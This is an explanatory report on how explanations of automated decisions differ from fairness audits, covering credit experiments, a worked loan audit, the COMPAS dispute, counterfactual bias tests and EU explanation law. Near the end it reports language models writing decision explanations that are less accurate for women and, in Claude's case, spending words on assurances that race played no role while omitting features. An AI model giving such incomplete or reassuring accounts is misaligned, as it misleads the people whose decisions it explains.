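Suppose 100 people lose their cases, ten of them wrongly. Without explanations, 50 people appeal, including five of the ten. With an informative explanation, 20 people might appeal, including nine of the ten. With an explanation that only soothes, 20 might still appeal, but including only two of the ten. Both explanations cut appeals by 60%, but if every justified appeal succeeds, one wrong ruling remains with the informative explanation and eight remain with the soothing one.

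An experiment could tell these apart by putting a mistake in some of the rulings, such as a wrong date that the explanation would reveal. A good explanation should make people more likely to appeal those rulings and less likely to appeal the others.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of letting litigants contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected may serve their dignity, but that feeling is not evidence that the ruling is correct. A fall in appeals is therefore not proof that a court's explanations are good, since litigants may appeal less because they feel respected, even when the rulings contain errors.

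*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier set of experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrows the gap. These experiments also measured perceptions. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. It is therefore unknown whether real litigants, with money or custody of a child at stake, would react the same way.

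### Telling faulty credit decisions from sound ones

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, ran an experiment in which some credit decisions did contain mistakes. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a planned sample of 8,860 people in four groups. Each participant judged five credit card decisions. Two were sound, and the other three each had a different fault: wrong data, too much reliance on one feature, or failure to consider a relevant one.

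The comparison group saw a table of six facts about the applicant, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. A note warned that the algorithm didn't always use all six facts. The other groups saw only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. Two of these groups also saw the averages and sources, and one of those two also saw the decision rule.

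For a soundly rejected applicant, the six facts included an income of £21,117 (average £43,166) and four debt collection accounts (average 0.10). The simplest of the other explanations gave only the four debt collection accounts, with a statement that they were the most important information and had lowered the chance of approval.

According to the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025), people who learned more about how an algorithm worked felt more confident in judging its decisions, but judged them worse on average. A lender that asked applicants only whether they felt well informed could therefore pick the less useful explanation.

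The FCA adds that the effect depended on the type of error. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from a finance trade body, says that simply listing the data made wrong inputs harder to spot but flawed logic easier to challenge. This may be because a wrong entry stands out more in a short list, while a reader can't notice that the algorithm ignored income if the explanation leaves income out.

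### Explanations that a reader can check

An explanation can help people catch mistakes if it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose a program says 8,051 is not prime. A heat map over the digits would be useless, but "83 × 97" lets anyone with a calculator confirm the answer. Most of the explanations in these experiments were more like the heat map. For example, a clinician who saw which part of the X-ray a model had used still had to work out the diagnosis.

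A useful explanation should also be less convincing when the answer is wrong. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, all similar in tone and length. A wrong recommendation therefore came with an argument about as polished as a right one's, so it is not surprising that people followed it.

When the system was wrong about a book review, however, explaining its choice made people 5% more accurate than showing its confidence alone. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the system less.

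Warning people that advice may be wrong is not enough if they can't find the right answer themselves. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Loan applicants can check a lender's facts about them more easily than they can check its model. The first refused applicant in the toy loan model can compare "no steady income on record" with their payslips, but can do little with an income share of −17.5. They also can't check whether a steady income should be worth 30 points, because that depends on how thousands of other borrowers repaid their loans.

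## How does explaining a decision differ from auditing a system for fairness?

A loan applicant who learns the true reason for a refusal still can't tell how the lender treats other people. A fairness audit tests how a system's decisions or errors differ between groups. These groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Auditors count results over many decisions and don't need to know why the lender refused any particular applicant.

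### Auditing the loan model

Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply to the lender that uses the toy loan model. The model doesn't use group as an input. The last two columns show the number of applicants of each kind in each group.

| A (steady income) | B (no missed payment) | C (long stay) | Score | Decision | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | approved | 40 | 20 |
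| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | approved | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approved | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refused | 5 | 21 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | refused | 15 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refused | 10 | 20 |

The lender approves 70 people from X and 49 from Y. The simplest group measure divides the lower approval rate by the higher one, which gives 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) traces the rule to hiring guidelines that California formalised in 1972 and federal agencies adopted in 1978.

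The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces the law against job discrimination, says in its guidelines that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will generally count as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if 7 of 10 applicants in one group are approved and 5 of 10 in another, the ratio is 0.71, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.86. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap as large as 70 approvals against 49 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency is about to withdraw this guidance.

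The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 94% of another has a ratio of 0.96, although it refuses the second group three times as often.

In the toy example, 16 of the 21 percentage points in the approval gap between X and Y come from applicants with a steady income and a missed payment. Each group has 25 such applicants. The lender approves 20 of them in X and 4 in Y, because most of those in X have lived at the same address for over two years and most of those in Y have not. Among all applicants, 75 people in X and 34 in Y have lived at their address that long, so the address feature is a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

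No explanation of a single refusal would reveal this. The second refused applicant's profile, with a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move, fits 5 people in X and 21 in Y. All 26 would get the same true explanation, that they would have been approved with either a clean payment record or a longer stay at their address. Changing the group label wouldn't alter any decision, because the label isn't an input to the model.

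The audit shows the gap but not why the lender refused each applicant. Of the 51 people refused in Y, 30 have no steady income, and the lender would refuse them no matter how long they had lived at one address.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the lender is right to use the address feature. Among people with a steady income and a missed payment, those who moved recently may default far more often than those who stayed. If so, the feature helps the lender avoid bad loans. If recent movers repay as often as the others, the lender is turning away 26 people, 21 of them from Y, for no benefit. Only repayment data could show which is true, and the lender has none for people it refused. It would have to lend to some of them as a trial, or find records from another lender.

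The ratio can improve even when the disadvantaged group gets fewer loans. If the lender dropped the address feature and kept everything else the same, it would approve 50 people in X and 45 in Y. The ratio would rise to 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but no applicant would gain, and 20 people in X and four in Y would be refused loans they would otherwise get. Lowering the threshold to 50 would instead approve everybody with a steady income, 75 in X and 70 in Y, for a ratio of 0.93, but the lender would have to lend to 26 people it now considers too risky.

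Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer choosing between two selection procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. A lender could apply the same principle by comparing how well the model predicts repayment with and without the address feature.

### The differences point by point

| | Explaining a decision | Auditing for fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
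| Question | Why did this applicant get this result? | How do decisions or errors differ between groups? |
| Unit | One case | A population of cases |
| Data needed | The applicant's features and the model | Many decisions with group labels and, for some measures, what happened afterwards |
| Standard | Faithfulness to the model | A norm of equal treatment |
| What can change the answer | Different features or a different model | Also a different mix of applicants |
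| Main users | Applicants and the staff who handle their cases | Lenders, regulators and courts |

Explaining a decision and auditing a system for fairness require different data, so an organisation may be able to do one and not the other. A lender that doesn't record its applicants' race can explain every refusal but can't compare approval rates by race. An outside researcher with a list of decisions and group labels can compare the rates without running the model.

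Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the decision, but a fairness audit needs someone to decide what equal treatment requires. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021), in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, observe that work on fairness should therefore draw on political philosophy, and work on explanation on the behavioural sciences. They add that explanations are much easier to personalise than standards of fairness. A lender can word its explanation differently for an accountant and a teenager, but it can't sensibly apply a different standard of fairness to each.

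Knowing how a model makes every decision doesn't always tell you what a fairness audit would. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) argues that this knowledge gives more robust assurance than an audit of whether the model behaves as expected, because people can dissect every part of the model. The toy model is a counterexample. Its formula is short and completely public, but the ratio of 0.70 can't be worked out from the formula alone, because it also depends on who applies. If the applicants in Y had the same mix of features as those in X, the same formula would give a ratio of 1.

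### Error rates and calibration

Approval rates ignore whether the decisions were correct. Error rates and calibration take into account what happened afterwards. Error rates start from people's actual behaviour. One example is the share of people refused among those who would have repaid. Calibration starts from the model's output, so a score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay equally often in every group. The same test works for a simple label such as "approved".

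Suppose we knew whether each of the 200 applicants would repay. In both groups, six out of seven approved applicants would repay, and so would one in three refused applicants.

| Measure | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repay, among those approved | 60 of 70 (86%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
| Would repay, among those refused | 10 of 30 (33%) | 17 of 51 (33%) |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 10 of 70 (14%) | 17 of 59 (29%) |
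| Approved, among those who would default | 10 of 30 (33%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |

The lender treats the groups alike on the measures in the first two rows, since an approval or a refusal means the same thing in both. But the third row shows that a reliable person in Y is twice as likely to be turned away as one in X. Both results are true of the same 200 decisions, and they differ because 70 people in X would repay and only 59 in Y would.

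### The COMPAS dispute

The same conflict caused a public argument over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The table is calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

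| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because similar shares of each group reoffended among those it had rated higher risk. The small remaining difference on that measure runs the other way, because a higher-risk rating slightly understated the risk of reoffending for Black defendants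 compared with white ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because the two measures can't both be equal when the groups reoffend at different rates. The arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of higher-risk people who do reoffend. Out of the whole group, a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ are reoffenders with a higher-risk rating, and a share $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ are non-reoffenders with one. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging gives

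$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different reoffending rates $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never rates a non-reoffender as higher risk. On ProPublica's figures, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if PPV and FNR had been identical for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants.

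The formula doesn't determine which measure should be equal. A judge who reads a rating wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours Northpointe's measure. ProPublica answered the company from the position of people wrongly classified as future criminals, who care how likely that mistake was. Legal scholars have often sided with the judge. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that most other researchers don't measure racial bias by unequal false positive rates. An explanation of one defendant's score couldn't settle this disagreement, because "you are 22 and have four prior convictions" would be true whichever side was right.

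The conflict is about making the measures equal, and a better model could still produce both fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives, citing work on less discriminatory alternatives to existing tools. A court should therefore not accept a high false positive rate as necessary for catching reoffenders until somebody has looked for a better tool.

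A tool can also pass an audit for one attribute and fail for another. Researchers still treat COMPAS scores as roughly calibrated by race, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) builds an experiment on that assumption. But ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk.

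Audits also depend on accurate outcome data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its dataset. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, on which Northpointe's defence relied, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The first and last rows of the table are therefore less reliable than the third and fourth.

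A deeper problem is that both ProPublica and the company counted arrests as reoffending, because nobody has a record of all crimes. Kirat and colleagues point out that arrest rates differ strongly by neighbourhood and race. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how much crime the first group commits. No group measure can detect this if it uses the same arrest records.

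### Would the decision change with the protected attribute?

A third kind of test changes one person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, keeps the other features the same and runs the model again. It resembles an explanation because it gives a counterfactual about one feature in a single case. It also checks for equal treatment, as an audit does, since a changed decision means that the model treats two otherwise identical people differently because of that attribute.

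In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) applied this test to a model they had trained on the Broward County data. The model predicted reoffending from race, age, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior convictions and whether the person had juvenile convictions. Switching the defendant's race between Black and white changed the prediction for 23 defendants but not for 992 others.

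Race still affected the calculation for those 992. The model added 0.177 to the logarithm of the odds of reoffending for Black defendants, raising the odds by about 19%. This is enough to flip a prediction only when the odds are already close to even, and the model's confidence in the flipped predictions was at most 54%. Testing only the decisions would miss the effect of race on most people, so it is better to compare scores as well.

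Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good result in a group audit. The toy loan model passes it for all 200 applicants, because the group isn't an input, but its approval ratio is 0.70. A lender can also pass the group audit while failing the individual test. Suppose it keeps a threshold of 60 for group X and lowers it to 50 for group Y. It would then approve the 21 people in Y who score 50, which brings approvals to 70 in each group and the ratio to exactly 1, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But those 21 people would be refused if they belonged to X, and the five people in X who score 50 would be approved if they belonged to Y, so the lender would fail the individual test for 26 applicants.

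A truthful explanation to one of those five people in X would have to mention the group. Deepak P and colleagues point out that when a system considers group membership to make its results fairer, an explanation that mentions ethnicity may strike the recipient as demeaning, while one that omits it is a worse explanation. They propose that the system should say it can't give an ordinary explanation, and instead explain how the decision follows from the system's stated fairness goals. This would be honest about the policy, but it wouldn't help the applicant find a mistake in their record.

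The test can also be too narrow, because it changes only the label and leaves everything connected with it in place. If people in Y move more often because landlords offer them shorter leases, then belonging to Y lowers their scores through their addresses. Measuring that effect would require knowing how they would have lived as members of X, and the model contains no information about that.

### Which explanations expose which problem?

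Dodge and colleagues also used their model to study whether explanations help people notice unfairness. They trained one version on the raw data and another on data processed to reduce racial bias. The processing changed the weight on being Black from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%. The raw version therefore had a bias across the whole model, as well as individual cases in which the prediction depended on race.

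In the study, 160 online workers in the US each received one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation.

| Style | Scope | What it showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Whole model | How strongly each feature counted for or against, as rows of plus and minus signs |
| Demographic | Whole model | For each category, such as an age band or a race, the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome |
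| Sensitivity | One decision | Which changes to the defendant's features would flip the prediction |
| Case-based | One decision | What share of identical people in the training data had the predicted outcome |

Each participant judged six defendants, including two from the cases where race could change the model's prediction. They first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with its explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

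On average, participants rated the processed model as fairer than the raw one, and the cases that race could flip as less fair than the others. The two local styles, which explained one decision, made the second difference more visible. The contrast was clearest between sensitivity and influence explanations (p = 0.02). The other comparisons between local and global styles were weaker, with p-values of 0.07 where Dodge and colleagues report them. The sensitivity style's advantage makes sense because its text could give participants the result of the individual test, stating outright that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white.

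The study found no clear evidence that any explanation style was best at revealing bias in the model as a whole, including global styles such as a list of every feature's influence. The global styles mainly increased confidence in the model's fairness among people who already trusted machine learning.

Participants' views on using race to predict crime also mattered. Dodge and colleagues expected sensitivity explanations to stand out most for the raw model, but found no significant effect (p = 0.66) until they accounted for these views (p = 0.03). The roughly one-third of participants who considered using race fair or were neutral didn't rate the raw model as less fair than the processed one. An explanation can therefore show people that race changed a prediction without convincing them that this is unfair.

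Case-based explanations tended to receive the lowest fairness ratings, though the difference was only marginally significant. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. The evidence was even weaker in 16% of the test cases, where fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was meant to support. The low ratings were a reaction to weak evidence about individuals, and they don't show that participants had noticed racial bias.

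The participants were not judges, and the study measured how fair they thought each prediction was, not whether they could identify a biased model. In two of every six cases they saw, changing the defendant's race could change the prediction. Such cases made up only about 2% of the data, so a reader of randomly chosen explanations would rarely see one. None of the four explanation styles reported the model's error rates for Black and white defendants, so no participant saw the kind of evidence on which ProPublica based its complaint.

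## Can explanations of single decisions show discrimination?

A person who suspects discrimination can usually examine only the decision made about them. An explanation of that decision may show whether a protected attribute changed the result. An auditor who can request many explanations may learn much more.

### Evidence for the person affected

Leben (2023) argues in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* that people who receive a bad decision value explanations mainly as evidence of whether it was fair. Two kinds of counterfactual provide this evidence. Positive evidence of fairness shows that a change within the person's control, such as paying off $2,000 of debt, would have led to approval. It is weaker if the change would have demanded more, such as paying off $5,000 and switching careers. Negative evidence of fairness shows that changing something irrelevant, such as the applicant's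 sex, would not have led to approval. Both rest on the principle that unequal treatment is acceptable only if it depends on things people could plausibly control.

Feature attributions don't meet this standard. If a large share of the decision is attributed to income, a woman still can't tell how much more income she needed, or whether the lender would have approved a man with the same income. Positive evidence doesn't have to help with the next application. "You would have qualified with fewer late payments in the last six months" counts, although the applicant can't change her past payments.

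Negative evidence resembles a test in US discrimination law that compares the complainant with a "similarly situated" person who lacks the protected attribute. Courts have struggled to define how similar the two must be. A counterfactual avoids this problem by comparing the applicant with the same applicant after one feature is changed. Critics object that race isn't a single feature that can be changed while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Leben replies that the test actually changes the features that best predict race, so it gives evidence about whether those features, as a group, influenced the decision.

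The toy loan model shows a problem with this reply. The second refused applicant (A=1, B=0, C=0) would have qualified with a longer stay at one address, and address is a proxy for group. This counterfactual is evidence of fairness if the applicant moved by choice, but of unfairness if landlords offer people in the applicant's group only short leases. The model contains no information about why anyone moved, so no explanation of its decision can establish which is the case.

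### What one counterfactual can reveal

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses a setting in which a company keeps its model secret but returns a decision and an explanation for each made-up applicant an auditor submits. The auditor knows what type of model it is and wants to find out whether it uses a particular feature, such as a postcode that might stand in for race. The model counts as using the feature if changing that feature alone would change the decision for at least one applicant.

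Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs until one gets different decisions. If one pair in 1,000 gets different decisions, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

For a linear model, a single counterfactual explanation is enough. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves everyone at or above a threshold. The applicants exactly on the threshold form a flat surface. The shortest route from any point to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, and here the perpendicular direction is the list of weights. The nearest approved case therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight:

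$$x' - x = \frac{t - w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Here $x$ is the refused applicant, $x'$ the nearest approved case, $w$ the list of weights, $t$ the threshold and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ the sum of the squared weights. The postcode differs between $x$ and $x'$ if and only if its weight is not zero.

Suppose a model approves everyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 50, in suitable units. An applicant whose income and savings are both 5 scores 35. The nearest approved case has an income of 6.8 and savings of 7.4. The increases of 1.8 and 2.4 have the same ratio as the weights, so the auditor can learn the relative weight of every feature from one query.

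This works only if the search measures straight-line distance and lets every feature vary, and searches for counterfactuals meant for applicants often do neither. A search that minimised the sum of absolute changes would raise only savings, by 3.75, and give no sign that the model uses income. A search that leaves out race because nobody can change it would also hide any use of race from the auditor.

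Other explanations reduce the number of queries by less. Anchors don't reduce it at all in the worst case, although typical anchors more than halved the queries needed to reconstruct a linear model of census incomes. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation. With trees trained on credit card defaults, their auditor needed 17 to 54 queries on average, depending on the tree's size, to discover that the tree used sex, while random testing needed 176 to 905.

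These audits show that a model uses a feature, but not how many people this affects or whether it is unlawful. They also assume that the company answers truthfully. An auditor can check a counterfactual by running it and searching for a closer one, but this takes more queries. If false anchors are likely, Yadav and colleagues advise testing random pairs and ignoring the explanations.

### Finding the people behind a gap

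An auditor can also run a counterfactual test on every decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes replacing each candidate's protected attributes and listed proxies with the advantaged group's values, keeping the qualifications the same, and scoring the candidate again. The difference between the two scores measures the bias in that decision. If the outcome also changes, the method flags the decision.

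Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so the main test used a model trained on US census records. An income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. The model's inputs were sex, race and whether the person was at least forty, along with education, working hours and type of employment. On 14,653 test records, women advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men.

The method flagged 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.90% of all decisions were rejections of candidates who would have advanced with the "advantaged" values. The other flagged candidates had advanced and would have been rejected with those values, so at least one of the values must have lowered scores.

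Barach reports that the size of the score difference identified the flagged decisions with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for picking members of disadvantaged groups. The higher figure overstates how useful the score difference is, because the same test produces both the score differences and the flags. An auditor who has run the test already has the full list of affected candidates.

Barach also ranked decisions by the share of their total attribution that belonged to protected attributes. This ranking was worse than guessing at identifying the decisions that changed when those attributes were changed, with an AUROC of 0.265. It ignores how close each decision was to the threshold. A woman far below the threshold may owe most of her low score to her sex and still fail if the model scores her as a man, while a small effect can decide the outcome for someone just below it. Barach concludes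 that the size of attributions alone can't identify the decisions that changed, although the experiment tested only their share of the total.

The itemised explanations were also incomplete. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the advantaged values. The explanation listed losses of 9.83 points for sex, 7.16 for age and 4.52 for race, which account for only 21.5 points of the 38-point difference. Barach calculated the list from a linear approximation of the model, which may explain the shortfall.

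Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below four-fifths. The test left education and working hours unchanged, and both are correlated with sex.

### When the protected attribute gets no share

Barach's model used sex and race directly. If a model doesn't use them, changing them has no effect on its decision, so the change can't reveal a gap between groups created by a proxy, such as address in the toy loan model.

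A model that takes a protected attribute as an input may be using it even when an explanation gives it a share of zero. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) point out that the explanation method may have credited the attribute's influence to a correlated feature. A share above zero doesn't prove discrimination, because some methods for making models fairer use the attribute deliberately.

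### Checking explanations from outside

A provider can give harmless-looking explanations for a biased model's decisions. Applicants could try to detect this by pooling the explanations they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many explanations they would need in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.

An explanation can be treated as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. With an anchor, the region is everyone who meets its conditions, and the rule is that they all get the same decision. With LIME or a gradient, the region is people similar to the applicant, and the rule is linear. The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, but can't run the model on anyone else. From this sample, the auditor has to estimate the share of explanations whose rule fails too often within its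 region.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people in the sample who fall inside the region the explanation covers. Let the locality λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. The sample size needed grows roughly as 1/λ. If a region covers one person in ten, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 people to check the explanation against. If it covers one in a million, the applicant will almost certainly be the only person in the sample who falls inside it.

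Regions can become this small even for simple models. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine people spread over three nested spheres and a model that gives people on the middle sphere a different decision from everyone else. For someone on the outer sphere, a linear explanation must either be wrong about at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one person in a billion.

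Anchors for small tables of data often cover enough people to check, but explanations of images generally don't. The framework leaves out SHAP, which doesn't define a region. The lower limit on the data needed is also a worst case. Any auditing method will fail for some model and set of explanations unless the sample is large enough.

This is consistent with the single-query result in *XAudit*, where the auditor chooses the query, knows that the model is linear and trusts the answer. A group of applicants has none of these advantages. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an outside auditor needs more access to the model. They add that explanations that pass their check could still mislead in other ways.

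### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Even an honest provider's explanations may be less reliable for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how often the simple model behind an explanation makes the same decision as the model it explains. The table shows how far fidelity for the lowest-scoring group fell below the average when they used LIME to explain neural networks.

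| Prediction | Groups compared | Shortfall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 |
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 6.9 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 0.8 |

For logistic regression models, the shortfall was at most 2.0 points. SHAP showed gaps only when its explanations left out some features. Retraining LIME's simple models with more weight on the cases they got wrong narrowed but did not close the gaps on three of the four datasets.

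The minority did not always get the worst explanations, but an example from Dai and colleagues shows how it can. A model approves majority applicants with a value above 5 on some feature and minority applicants with a value above 6. LIME fits one boundary for everyone, which ends up close to 5 because the majority makes up 73% of the data. The model refuses a minority applicant with a value of 5.5, but LIME's explanation implies approval.

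Such errors can mislead an auditor who estimates approval rates from explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated gap in approval rates equals the difference between the explanations' average errors for the two groups. Suppose a model approves 70% of one group and 49% of another. If the explanations imply the correct 70% for the first group but 59% for the second, the auditor will find a gap of 11 points instead of 21.

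Simulations in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) suggest several reasons why explanation quality differs between groups. The gaps grew when groups had different mixes of features, when the link between features and outcomes differed by group, and when the data left out relevant features. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

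Language models show similar gaps. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to five small language models. Explanation quality differed between male and female inputs by a statistically significant amount in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons, and in 54.8% the effect size (Cohen's d) was also at least 0.2. Gaps remained in models trained from scratch on sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words. However, those models had to identify gender, and gaps were less common when the task was to predict reoffending.

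Translating an attribution into plain language can introduce new errors. For *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models turn SHAP results into explanations for people who had received unfavorable decisions. In a sample of 100 Saudi employees, GPT-4o-mini correctly stated whether the most important feature had helped or hurt for 70% of men but 37% of women. It usually described one to five years of experience as a weakness when that experience had counted in the employee's favor in the predictive model. 53% of the women had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model can't fix an error like this, because it depends on experience.

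The two most accurate language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no such gaps in accuracy, but their explanations could still differ in content. When Claude knew the race of non-white law school applicants, it mentioned 14.7% of the less important features in its explanations, compared with 28.0% when it didn't. It used part of the word limit to give assurances that race had played no role. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that language models' justifications varied between groups in complexity and hedging, but these are differences in wording rather than faithfulness.

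Explanations that are equally accurate for different groups might not be equally useful to them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, reports that no existing measure captures whether all groups can understand explanations and act on them equally well.

### Using both kinds of evidence

If a fairness audit finds a gap, explanations can suggest which feature to test next. In the worked audit, the average score is 69.5 in group X and 60.8 in group Y. The first two columns of numbers in the table divide this 8.7-point gap among the features by averaging each group's Shapley shares, using two reference cases. The last two columns show how many refusals each feature would reverse if it alone changed from no to yes.

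| Feature | Part of gap, reference A=B=C=1 | Part of gap, reference A=B=C=0 | Refusals reversed in X | Refusals reversed in Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 1.5 | 5.1 | 25 | 30 |
| Payments | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| Address | 7.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 21 |

The counterfactuals can't separate the effect of missed payments from that of address, because changing either would reverse the same 26 refusals. The average shares rule out missed payments, since each group has 25 people with one. But they don't show whether income or address matters more, because that depends on the reference case.

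The auditor therefore has two features to test, and can separate their effects by comparing people with the same income status and payment record. The worked audit did this for applicants with a steady income and a missed payment. Most of the approval gap arose among those applicants, and only the address feature could explain it.

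## When does the law require an explanation, and when an audit?

Most laws impose either a duty to explain, which gives a person information about a decision in their own case, or a duty to audit, which makes an organisation compare results across groups, usually for regulators or the public. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
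| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation on request, and a human review | One fully automated decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | One decision based on a high-risk system |
| US Regulation B, notice rule | Specific reasons for refusing credit | One decision |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A published bias audit of a hiring tool every year | Many decisions |
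| US disparate-impact rules | No audit as such, but liability for unjustified gaps between groups | Many decisions |
| Australian privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | A general statement in the privacy policy | No particular decision |

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

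The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, so legal scholars long disagreed about whether the right existed, as *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025) describes. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the right exists.

In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight. But the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

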